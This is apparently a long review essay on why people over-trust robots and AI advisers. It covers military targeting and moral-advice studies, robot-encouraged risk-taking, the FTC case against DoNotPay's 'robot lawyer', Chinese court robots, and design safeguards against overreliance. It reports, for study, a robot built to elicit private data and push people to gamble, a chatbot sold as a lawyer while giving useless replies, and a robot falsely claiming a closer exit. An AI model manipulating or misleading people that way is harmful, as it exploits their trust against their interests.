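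The robot's frequent disagreement was only weak evidence that it was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked this out from it. The robot disagreed with them six times in 12, and a robot with 90% accuracy would have disagreed about four times. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely from a robot that guesses as from one that is 90% accurate. Participants weren't told the right answers, so they had no good way to find out whether the robot was faulty.

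The experiment therefore shows that people will give a lot of weight to an untested machine's advice, but not that they would keep doing so after watching it fail. Many real decisions also lack this feedback, because an operator may never learn who was in the building.

### Perceived intelligence or rank?

Holbrook and colleagues think it more likely that people gave way because they thought the robot was good at the task than because they felt they ought to obey it. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In Experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who saw a bigger gap between the two gave way more.

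This is reasonable evidence for authority of knowledge, but participants gave the ratings after the task. Some may have decided the robot must be clever because they had kept following it, much as people in the staged fire inferred their trust from their own actions. The researchers also gave no robot a higher rank than another, so they couldn't measure what rank would have added. They acknowledge that people may also have had other motives to conform.

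Social pressure from the robot can't have been the main reason people gave way, because they also gave way to the silent box in 65% of disagreements. Politeness is still a possible motive with the talking robots, which kept pressing their case with remarks such as "Thank you for changing your mind".

### When people can check for themselves

People were much harder to sway in an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task three years earlier.

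In the easier rounds, where people could consult a visual guide, cadets followed the AI's advice to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to the researchers' statistical model. Even these rates seem to include trials in which the advice matched a wrong first answer, so people had no reason to switch. That would understate how often people gave in. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time has a similar problem, because it seems to count people whose first answer was already right.

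Two differences from the drone task could explain much of the contrast. Kahn's participants had five practice rounds with feedback, so they had some idea of their own ability, and they could look at the aircraft again instead of relying on memory. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied these conditions. Repeating the drone task with feedback for half of the participants would test whether feedback makes a difference.

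The reason the cadets did better than the public is less clear. Kahn and colleagues point to military training and education about AI. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, which is about the same as guessing. The cadets still made fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and the year they took part.

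An Australian experiment found no significant effect of AI advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 54 trainee officers videos of a stranger approaching a colleague and producing either a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone. The trainees decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels, right or wrong, like those from image-recognition software. The labels made no significant difference, so the team darkened and blurred the videos and tested 27 other trainees, but again found no significant difference.

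The researchers limit their conclusion to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The second round produced only about 54 decisions for each type of label in each set of videos, so it could have missed a difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

Teaching soldiers to simply distrust machines would be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

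### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied a moral choice rather than a question of fact, such as whether a photograph had an enemy symbol. They asked how a robot would influence that choice among people who had got used to working with it. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. For 41 of them the adviser was Furhat, the talking robot head from the medicine experiments, and for 21 it was a human.

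The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose from five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. After choosing, they received a written recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and chose again. They then received a second recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths instead, and made a final choice.

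After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their answer. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. The typical choice moved one step towards sacrificing civilians and then back.

Many of the cadets with a robot adviser doubted that it had any moral standing. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice." One cadet wrote of the human adviser, "He's an idiot," but nobody questioned whether the human adviser was capable of moral reasoning.

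These comments are consistent with the behavioural results, because about half of the cadets did not move after the first recommendation. Overall, doubts about machine morality didn't make the robot much less influential than the human in this study, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. One cadet with a human adviser couldn't remember who the adviser was, so some cadets may have responded to the written text and not to its source.

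Tossell and colleagues describe the final change as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. The second recommendation was closer to what most cadets had chosen at the start, so they could have been returning to their own view or just following the latest advice. But 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they began, and only one ended up less so. Returning to their original views wouldn't explain this by itself, so the second recommendation probably influenced them too. Giving half of the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order would have helped separate the two explanations, as would asking another group the same question three times with no advice.

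### Deferring on facts and deferring on morals

Tossell and colleagues distinguish epistemic trust, which means relying on an adviser's better information or reasoning, from moral trust, which means being willing to endorse its values. The cadet who wanted the robot only "for intel" had some epistemic trust in it but little moral trust.

Comparing r and h works for factual questions because somebody could in principle check who was right. There is no agreed answer to how many soldiers should die to save a given number of civilians, so nobody can calculate how often a robot is right about it. But some moral questions have a settled legal answer. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that combatants may not intentionally target non-combatants. If "sacrificing" civilians meant deliberately killing them, the first recommendation was wrong by a standard that officers have to follow, because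 it was advice to break the laws of war.

People who change their minds after moral advice also aren't necessarily deferring to the adviser. The drone robot gave only a verdict, so anyone who switched had to rely on its supposed ability to see and remember. The cadets could assess the recommendation to minimise total deaths for themselves, and several justified their new choice by saying it had the lowest death toll. Fewer than 8% of their explanations amounted to "just following" the adviser. Some of the 49% may therefore have found the argument convincing regardless of who made it, so comparing them with the 58% from the drone task doesn't show that people defer less on morals than on facts.

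Other studies find that moral advice from machines can change decisions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators advised by either an aggressive or a cautious AI, and the advice influenced their choices in morally difficult cases. *Split-Second Decisions* reports that AI support made cadets and officers more likely to follow recommendations that were wrong and morally questionable, though time pressure didn't make this worse. In a doctoral dissertation on advice about moral dilemmas, Wolff found that AI and human advisers had similar influence. Advice to respect a moral rule changed people's choices, but advice to produce the best overall outcome had little effect. That may partly explain why the cadets so readily accepted the recommendation to protect civilians.

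Outside the military, people don't always doubt a machine's moral advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers from GPT-4, a language model without a body, with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. People found the two sets of answers about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. But these answers were about everyday dilemmas, where much less is at stake than in a decision to kill.

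A person who follows a machine's advice to attack is still responsible for the attack, but may feel less responsible. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that had 36 Belgian cadets and officers decide whether to launch drone strikes. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 when they had AI support. The drop is small, and participants still felt largely responsible.

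Using a robot for facts and leaving the moral decision to a human is sensible, but it protects people less than it seems to. In Holbrook's experiments, the robot gave opinions only about which symbol the photograph had carried, yet people changed their decisions on whether to fire roughly as often as they changed their identifications. An officer who would never accept a robot's view on whether civilians may be killed could still kill them because the robot had misidentified them as enemies.

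## Financial and legal advice from robots and software

People who get financial or legal advice from a machine usually have time for a second opinion, unlike an officer deciding whether to fire a weapon. But they tend to ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the reply. A poor investment can look sensible for years, and a missing clause in a contract can go unnoticed until someone breaks the contract.

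Most machines that give financial or legal advice are software without a body. Research on how physical robots influence what people do with money mostly uses laboratory games played for small sums.

### A robot that urged players on

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) had 180 psychology students, most of them women, inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each press of the space bar pumped the balloon up a little and added a penny to its value. Players could collect the money at any time and move on to the next balloon, but they lost it if the balloon burst first.

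A third of the students played alone. Another third played with the humanoid robot Pepper beside them, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the rest, Pepper gave the instructions and also urged them on with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when they collected before 50 pumps or when a balloon burst.

The table shows how much higher the encouraged students scored than the other two groups. The first two columns compare medians and the last compares averages.

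| Compared with | Pumps | Burst balloons | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students playing alone | +23% | +38% | +20% |
| Students with the silent robot | +22% | +38% | +16% |

The encouraged students took more risk, burst more balloons and still earned more money, and the odds explain why. The first pump had a 1 in 128 chance of bursting the balloon, the second 1 in 127, and so on, so a balloon survived k pumps with probability (128 − k)/128. Someone who planned to stop after k pumps would earn, on average,

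k(128 − k)/128 pence.

Average earnings are highest at 64 pumps, at 32 pence, compared with about 23 pence for stopping at 30 and about 30 pence for stopping at 50. Pepper therefore gave good advice when it objected to people stopping before 50. The experiment shows that a robot can influence how much risk people take, but it isn't an example of overreliance, because following the robot served these students better on average than their own caution did.

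Hanoch and colleagues also found that after a balloon burst, students playing alone typically made 19% fewer pumps on the next balloon than on the one before the burst. The students encouraged by the robot did not cut back, and Hanoch and colleagues think the encouragement overrode what they had just experienced. That may be right, but the students with the silent robot didn't cut back significantly either. Cutting back wasn't necessarily wise, because the computer set each bursting point at random, so one burst didn't help predict the next. Students who didn't know the odds could still reasonably have taken an early burst as a warning.

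Pepper's script would have been the same with weaker balloons. If every balloon had burst by the 60th pump, stopping at 30 would have earned the most, 15 pence on average, while stopping at 50 would have earned about 8. A second experiment with such balloons could test whether people stop listening to a robot whose advice is costing them money.

The evidence that the robot changed behaviour is reasonably good, though weaker than it looks from the published p-values for pumps. That test seems to allow too little for how much bolder some people are than others. The difference in earnings is more reliable evidence (p = 0.02 against students playing alone, and 0.03 against those with the silent robot). But no group saw the same remarks as text on the screen, so the encouragement may have mattered more than the robot.

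*Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* describes another balloon experiment, in which 56 people played a baseline round, then a second with a robot that suggested when to inflate and when to collect. How much they inflated the balloons changed significantly between rounds, whether or not they had been able to customise the robot. Practice could account for some of the change, since the round with the robot always came second.

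Hanoch and colleagues describe the robot's influence as peer pressure, but other evidence that robots can exert peer pressure is mixed. According to *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, people in some experiments went along with a group of robots that all gave the same wrong answer, while another experiment found no such effect.

### A treasure hunt that ended in a gamble

Pepper had nothing to gain from the students' choices. *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes a study closer to a confidence trick. The study followed the hacker Kevin Mitnick's well-known model of social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing information or acting against their own interests.

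The humanoid robot iCub first asked participants private questions that a fraudster would want answered. It then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt and, once they had won some money, tried to get them to gamble it. Aroyo and colleagues report that people tended to trust the robot, disclosed sensitive information, followed its suggestions and gambled.

The robot asked its private questions before it gave any clues, so the trust it earned in the hunt can't explain why people answered them. They may have answered out of politeness, or because they assumed a university would protect what they said.

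The hunt could help explain the gamble, though. A robot that gives good clues to the treasure has shown some competence, and a participant could reasonably think it had useful information about the bet as well. But good clues are much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a swindler also starts with tips that work. Someone who gambled because the robot had been right so far may have misjudged its purpose, even if they were right that it had good information.

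Whether gambling was a mistake also depends on the odds. A bet that either doubles the money or loses it all pays off on average only if the chance of winning is above one half. Some people will take a worse bet for fun with money they have only just received.

### From winnings to savings

Neither experiment put people's own savings at risk. Even a perfect player of the balloon game would have earned only about £9.60 on average. The one-dollar bonus in the simulated evacuations suggested that people take a robot's failures more lightly when little is at stake, so they would probably be more careful with a pension than they were in the balloon game.

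But they would also find it much harder to learn from experience. A balloon player sees 30 results in one session, while a saver may look at one result a year, and luck accounts for much of it. Suppose that one adviser's portfolio beats another's by one percentage point a year on average, but that the gap in any single year typically varies by five points either way. For the average gap to reach twice its margin of error, the usual rough standard for telling skill from luck, a client would need

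(2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years

of results. People in the experiment with the cat-feeding robot at least found out when it failed. A client with a mediocre financial adviser may never find out, so greater care doesn't guarantee better-calibrated trust.

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, are software despite the name. They typically choose a mix of funds based on a client's answers about age, income, goals and willingness to take risks. They then buy and sell automatically to maintain that mix as prices change.

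A client follows such a program by leaving it alone, whereas the balloon players had to press a key to risk each extra penny. To override the program, the client has to withdraw money, change the settings or answer the questions differently. Many clients may stay with its plan because they are busy or have forgotten about it, so the share who stay isn't a good measure of trust.

The best reason to override an investment program is having information that the program lacks. Somebody who has just lost their job, or who plans to buy a house next year, may need cash much sooner than they said when they signed up. A client who never updates their answers may therefore be relying on the software too much. A fall in the market is a weaker reason to override it, because the program has the same prices as the client and its plan should already allow for bad years, so a client who sells in a panic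 may be relying on it too little.

In the United States, a firm that uses software to manage people's investments generally has to register as an investment adviser and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in their best interest. This duty applies whether a person or a program chooses the funds. Clients can reasonably take some comfort from it, but it doesn't guarantee that their investments will do well.

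Hanoch and colleagues say their results can't show whether on-screen characters or digital assistants would influence people as their robot did. It's equally unclear whether clients would follow a program's financial advice more readily if the program spoke through a humanoid robot in a bank branch.

### The company that sold a "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, an online subscription service that cost $36 every two months, also has no physical body. It advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could sue anyone at the press of a button, according to the *Complaint* issued in January 2025 by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so what follows is the FTC's account.

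The company offered help with parking tickets, divorce agreements, restraining orders and much else. It promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment, and warned people against templates, saying that legal matters require proper knowledge. Its website displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the service favourably with human lawyers, but a high-school student had written it for the newspaper's site for young people's work.

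Some of the features were very basic. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot then asked for further questions, but whatever the person typed, it replied with the same irrelevant message about saving their personal details. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be expensive. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but could not.

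According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees hadn't checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice from most of those features, and it hadn't hired lawyers to do so. The service's software included a connection to ChatGPT, but none of it had been trained on a complete and current collection of American laws and court decisions. A current language model could easily ask the follow-up questions that DoNotPay's chatbot skipped, but it would still need testing before anyone could honestly sell it as the equal of a lawyer.

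This is a clear case of a machine being presented as an expert without evidence, but it doesn't measure overtrust, because the FTC didn't count how many customers acted on bad advice. Some customers complained that the service had ignored important legal issues or produced unusable documents, but those at greatest risk were the ones who thought their documents were fine.

The danger also depended on what people used the service for. Someone who sends a weak appeal against a parking ticket usually loses little, because they would have had to pay the fine anyway. But an assault victim can lose the right to sue if the legal time limit passes while they wait for a reply to a useless letter. The advertisements implied that the service could avoid such time limits, among other things.

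In November 2021, years before the FTC acted, the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating whether DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. In January 2022, the company's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer". The FTC says DoNotPay was still using it in late 2023, after a formal notice from the Bar and a second assurance that the phrase was gone.

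### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless the company has good evidence. The evidence must be tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The same rule covers claims about any other professional service the company sells online, such as accounting or medical advice. The order lasts at least 20 years.

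DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000, the price of about 5,400 of its two-month subscriptions, and email everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. The email says that the FTC considers some of the advertising false or unsupported, but it doesn't suggest that customers have their documents checked. Someone who made a custody agreement with the service in 2022 could easily read the email as news about marketing, although the agreement itself may be faulty.

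Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and an explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before the system's release and throughout its use. In its replies, the FTC (2025) declined to add these requirements, saying that the order already dealt with the deception in the case by requiring the company to have evidence before making such claims.

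The order controls DoNotPay's claims about its product but not the product's quality. The company could presumably still sell an untested letter-writer if it made modest claims and didn't imply that the product was as good as a lawyer. Customers might then trust it less, which would be an improvement. But confident legal language can persuade people that a letter is good even without an advertisement, and the order would do little about that.

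Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case, writing in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that relying on inadequate contracts and court filings could have "ruinous consequences" for customers. He said he was not endorsing the California Bar's position. The FTC doesn't enforce licensing laws, and he doubted that protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a computer could give accurate legal advice, or if a company honestly sold something less.

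He has a point, since many people who use a cheap legal service would otherwise have no help. For them, the service only needs to do better than they would on their own, which is a much lower standard than matching a lawyer. But customers can make that comparison only if someone has measured how good the service is, and the FTC says DoNotPay had not measured it.

### Robots in court lobbies

Some Chinese courts have used physical robots to answer legal questions. *Courts embrace AI to improve efficiency* (Cao, 2017) describes Xiao Fa, a vaguely humanoid robot that was introduced at a Beijing court in October 2017 and was already in use at more than 100 courts. Visitors could speak to it, type, or write on its screen, and it replied aloud or gave them a printout. It explained how to bring a lawsuit and could look up laws and earlier judgments. It could also direct people to the right service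 window, and legal professionals had tested it before it was introduced in Beijing, according to China Daily (2017).

A similar robot at Shanghai's Higher People's Court explained how to file a case and where to hand in the documents. SHINE's *'Cute' robot employed as legal adviser may reduce frustrations* reports that an official there hoped its cuteness would make visitors less frustrated. A cute robot may well calm people, but its appearance doesn't indicate whether its legal information is correct.

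Du Xiangyang, the founder of Xiao Fa's maker, told Cao that the company offered only "possible solutions, not model answers". That is a sensible limit, but visitors meet the robot inside a court, among court staff, and could easily take its reply as the court's own position. Going to the wrong window would waste only a few minutes, but they could lose their case if the robot gives them the wrong deadline.

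In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that AI must never decide a case in place of a judge and that its results are only for reference. Users may refuse to use the AI or stop using it at any time, and courts must explain its abilities and limits in easily understood terms.

The rules encourage courts to develop AI that answers questions about lawsuits and predicts their outcomes. They don't mention lobby robots, but on a plain reading, a robot may tell a visitor how to file a claim and perhaps how similar cases ended, as long as it makes its limits clear. It can't promise a result, because the judge is free to ignore what it said.

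Newer guidance focuses on the people who work in the courts. In May 2026, Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and its research partners published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out tasks on its own. It warns that judges may delegate too much to agents, either because they misjudge what agents can do or because delegating is convenient. The guide forbids agents from offering suggested judgments or one-click conclusions, and says that systems should intercept requests for them. It has no equivalent rule for lobby robots when visitors ask whether they will win their cases.

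American courts distinguish legal information from legal advice, a distinction that would help with such questions. *How to talk to your court users about AI*, from the National Center for State Courts, tells court staff to know their own policy on the two. Broadly, "this is the form for a small claim" is information, while "you should sue" is advice. It is easy to slip from one to the other in conversation. A robot that says people have three years to sue is giving information, but if it tells a particular visitor that there is still time, it is giving advice, because it has applied the law to that person's case.

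It is unclear how much visitors relied on the Chinese robots. The company told Cao that its separate service on WeChat, a messaging app, received more than 30,000 requests a day and answered 85% of them immediately, though an immediate answer could still be wrong. Du also said that the public preferred the app to the robots because it was available at any time. This suggests that people cared more about getting the information than about talking to a robot, but it doesn't show whether they checked what they were told.

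### What a licence adds

Human lawyers have to qualify, keep their clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and a regulator can stop them from practising. Investment advisers have a duty to act in their clients' interests. People who can't judge the advice itself can therefore still trust a professional, partly because professionals who betray their clients can be punished.

Confidentiality rules protect clients when they answer a lawyer's private questions. A machine can sound just as professional without offering that protection. The people who answered questions from the robot iCub had no such protection from it, though the university presumably had rules of its own. Answering a fluent chatbot's questions about a divorce or a debt may feel like talking to a lawyer, even if the company behind it has promised nothing about what it will do with the answers.

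The important difference between the two fields is who is responsible for the machine's advice. A registered investment firm still owes its duty to clients when software picks their funds, so the software has a kind of delegated authority. No lawyer was responsible for the advice DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" gave its customers. The robots in Chinese courts had the courts' backing, but court rules treat AI output as reference material, not a decision.

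For financial advice software, a duty of loyalty to clients is at least as important as evidence of competence. Requiring evidence, as the FTC did, helps ensure that a program is competent, but does less to ensure that it serves its clients' interests. A program could give excellent advice in tests and still steer clients towards the funds that earn its owner the highest fees. The 100-year calculation suggests that few clients would discover this from their returns.

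A tested and accurate legal program might serve people well without a licence, as Ferguson suggests, particularly for small claims that no lawyer would take. But when it makes a mistake, the customer needs someone to hold responsible. A sensible compromise would let companies offer such services if they publish their error rates and accept liability for bad advice. These conditions would also give companies a reason to tell customers when to see a lawyer.

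## Design measures that have been tried against overtrust

Publishing a program's error rate helps customers decide whether to use it, but people already following a robot also need to notice when it is wrong. A good safeguard reduces how often they follow wrong instructions more than it reduces how often they follow right ones. Studies that measure only self-reported trust can't show whether a safeguard does this, because trust ratings often change while behaviour stays the same.

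### Warnings and a run of successes

The easiest measure is to tell people that the robot can make mistakes. The robot in the targeting experiments told people this, but they still reversed 58% of the identifications it disputed.

Ullrich and colleagues tried more vivid warnings in their cat-feeding experiment. Before the imaginary holiday, half of the participants read negative customer reviews and half read enthusiastic ones. Half also watched a video of the robot getting a meal wrong, while the others saw it succeed. The bad reviews lowered initial trust from 5.3 to 4.7 out of 10, and the video of the failure lowered it from 6.5 to 3.5. After one week without faults, the gap between the two video groups had shrunk to less than a point.

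Neither warning significantly changed how often people checked on the cat or whether it died. The cat died for 52% of those who had seen the robot fail and 64% of those who had seen it succeed. Ullrich and colleagues had about 55 people in each group and would have needed about 260 to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size, so the video may still have helped a little.

The robot's run of successes had a much clearer effect. Average trust rose from 5.0 before the holiday to 7.8 after three faultless weeks, while checks fell from 3.2 a week to 2.3, and 58% of participants lost the cat. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have saved it every time. Participants checked almost that often in the first week, so a regular reminder to check might have helped more than a better warning.

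Ullrich and colleagues also discuss machines that fail harmlessly on purpose, such as a coffee maker that overfills every third cup so that its owner keeps monitoring it. They admit that this would annoy people, and suggest small quirks such as imperfect grammar as a gentler reminder. Neither idea helps people tell when to be careful. People can't tell from a robot's bad grammar whether its map is out of date, and an evacuation robot can't deliberately send people the wrong way to keep them alert.

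Warnings may also fail because people understand them but still react to the robot socially. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can respond to a social robot as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't, much as they grow attached to film characters. That may be true of friendly robots, but it doesn't explain why people in the targeting experiments deferred almost as often to a silent box.

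### Explanations

An explanation should let people judge the robot's reasons and reject bad ones. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues added explanations to the simulated evacuation in which a crowd runs one way and a robot that has already made a mistake points the other. About 60 people saw each message, and the figure for no message comes from the earlier crowd experiment.

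| The robot's request | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The phrase "Because I am a robot" gives no actual reason. The researchers borrowed the idea from experiments in the 1970s in which people granted requests more readily when given an empty reason. Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message.

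Both exits were equally far away, so the last message's claim of a closer exit was false. Even so, almost four times as many people followed the robot when it gave this message as when it stayed silent. A robot with a wrong map could make the same claim, and presumably just as many people would follow it. The experiment shows that explanations increase compliance, but it does not show that they help people tell good directions from bad ones.

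A 64-word explanation persuaded no more people than a 14-word one (39% compared with 42%), and people who saw the longer one took 7.5 seconds more to get out, in a simulation that typically took about half a minute. The evidence for this delay is weaker than the paper reports, because the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not 0.004.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used a computer program rather than a robot to test whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Each of the 126 participants steered a ship around a screen with six other ships and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing theirs. From the sixth move, the program highlighted the most likely ship. Half of the participants also saw the reason it was highlighted, for example that it had shadowed their ship for 13 of the last 15 moves.

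When the program highlighted the wrong ship, people followed it 71% of the time. The rate was 68% without an explanation and 74% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanation did raise trust, from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7. People paused when the explanation first appeared, so they had probably read it, but to check it they had to remember how several ships had moved.

People followed about 71% of the program's wrong suggestions, but relying on it was usually reasonable. It was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right about 50% of the time. With its help they reached 75%, so they would probably have done better by following it every time. But they were poor at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. Their overall agreement rate implies that they followed about 89% of its right suggestions, not much more than the 71% for wrong ones. They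 also did worse after the program was removed than they had at the start, so they had learned little from watching it work.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that most people followed the medication robot whether or not it explained itself.

### Showing how sure the robot is

A confidence display can change from moment to moment, so in principle it could help people adjust their trust as the robot's reliability changes. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested this idea on driverless cars that meet pedestrians. People trusted the car more when it displayed high confidence. Twelve interviewees said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, while eight said they would trust it less. These responses don't show whether anyone would cross more safely. A display of high confidence could even encourage people to step out without checking the next lane.

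The display also has to be accurate. Programs that classify images often report a probability that their chosen label is correct, which can be high even when the label is wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, trained a second network to predict whether the first one's answer was correct. When the predicted chance of a correct answer was low, the program asked its human partner for help. People trusted this program about 40% more than an equally accurate one without the second network, and the team performed 5% better. The behavioural gain is encouraging, but the study had only two rounds of eight people.

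The first round's rule for requesting help would be a poor safeguard against overtrust. The program at first asked for help whenever its confidence was below 50%, and it lowered that threshold by five percentage points each time the person didn't help. Someone who didn't help because they trusted the program too much would therefore get fewer and fewer requests.

Robots can also signal uncertainty through movement. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that explicit displays demand attention and describes hesitation as an alternative. People in a smoky corridor might notice a robot slowing down sooner than a displayed percentage, but they might also wait behind it, as two people did at the dark room in the staged fire.

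### Prompts when people rely on a robot too much

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested prompts that appear only when someone seems to be relying on a machine when they shouldn't. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm cut this to 50%. Participants who examined the photographs themselves were right more than 80% of the time in both kinds of weather.

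An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability, but among people who received no prompts, the share of inspections done by eye did not rise significantly in the storm (from 15% to 22%).

A program can't observe trust directly, so Okamura and Yamada inferred it from people's choices. Someone who chooses the automatic inspection presumably believes that the drone is more reliable than they are. If the drone's actual reliability r is lower than the person's own, h, that belief is wrong. The program followed these steps:

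1. Record whether the person chooses automatic or manual inspection.
2. Compare r and h under the current conditions.
3. If the person chose automatic inspection although h > r, mark the choice as overtrust.
4. If the program also marked at least one of the two previous choices, show the prompt.
5. Repeat at the next checkpoint.

The fourth step stops a single lapse from triggering a prompt. The groups received different prompts, and the table shows what each group did in the storm.

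| Prompt | People | Inspected by eye | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 29 | 63% | 72% |

Only the written prompt led to significantly more manual inspections than no prompt. The differences in accuracy weren't significant, but the 12-point gain is about what the extra inspections should produce. If people are right 88% of the time by eye and the drone is right 50% of the time, accuracy would be 74% when people inspect 63% of checkpoints themselves and 58% when they inspect 22%.

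This experiment is the best evidence that a safeguard can change behaviour, but the written prompt was also advice from a machine, and it was always right. People may have obeyed it without thinking again about the drone. If so, a false prompt would mislead them just as easily. No participants saw the same prompt at random moments, so the experiment can't show how much the timing mattered.

The second step is the hardest for a real robot. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, so their program could detect when reliability dropped. In the imaginary building, the robot's map shows the blocked corridor as open, so the robot would not give a prompt. The program also needs at least two choices from the same person, and someone in a fire may make only one. It would suit a robot that people use every day, such as one that feeds a cat or manages medicines.

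In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted a program's advice to how much people said they trusted it. Doctors diagnosing invented patients accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. In one version, the program added reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust rose above 8 out of 10. This cut overreliance by 10% to 23% among doctors and among laypeople answering science questions. Forcing the laypeople to pause for ten seconds also reduced their overreliance.

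Giving reasons against the advice every time worked less well than giving them selectively, possibly because people stopped reading them closely. But Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't predict high or low trust well enough from behaviour, so the program needed people to rate their trust after every question, which a robot in a corridor can't stop to ask them to do.

### Deciding before the robot speaks

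Asking people to commit to an answer before they get the robot's advice clearly isn't enough to prevent overtrust, although it should protect their judgement from the robot's influence and make any disagreement obvious. The doctors all gave their own diagnosis before they saw the program's, and people in the targeting experiments also answered before the robot did, yet both groups still relied too much on the advice. Committing first may have reduced this overreliance, but neither study compared these groups with people who heard the advice straight away.

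A medication robot could easily ask when the user thinks the next dose is due before giving the scheduled time, and suggest calling the pharmacy if the two differ. For a fire, people would have to decide how to get out much earlier, for example by learning two ways out during a drill. Both ideas are untested.

Doubts help only if people act on them. *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang, describes a participant cooking under a robot supervisor. The participant asked, "What if it is wrong?", double-checked the recipe and then used the wrong ingredient anyway.

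### When an apology works too well

Researchers call a robot's attempts to regain people's trust after a failure "trust repair". They often treat recovered trust as a success, but if the robot is no more reliable than before, people were right to lose trust in it.

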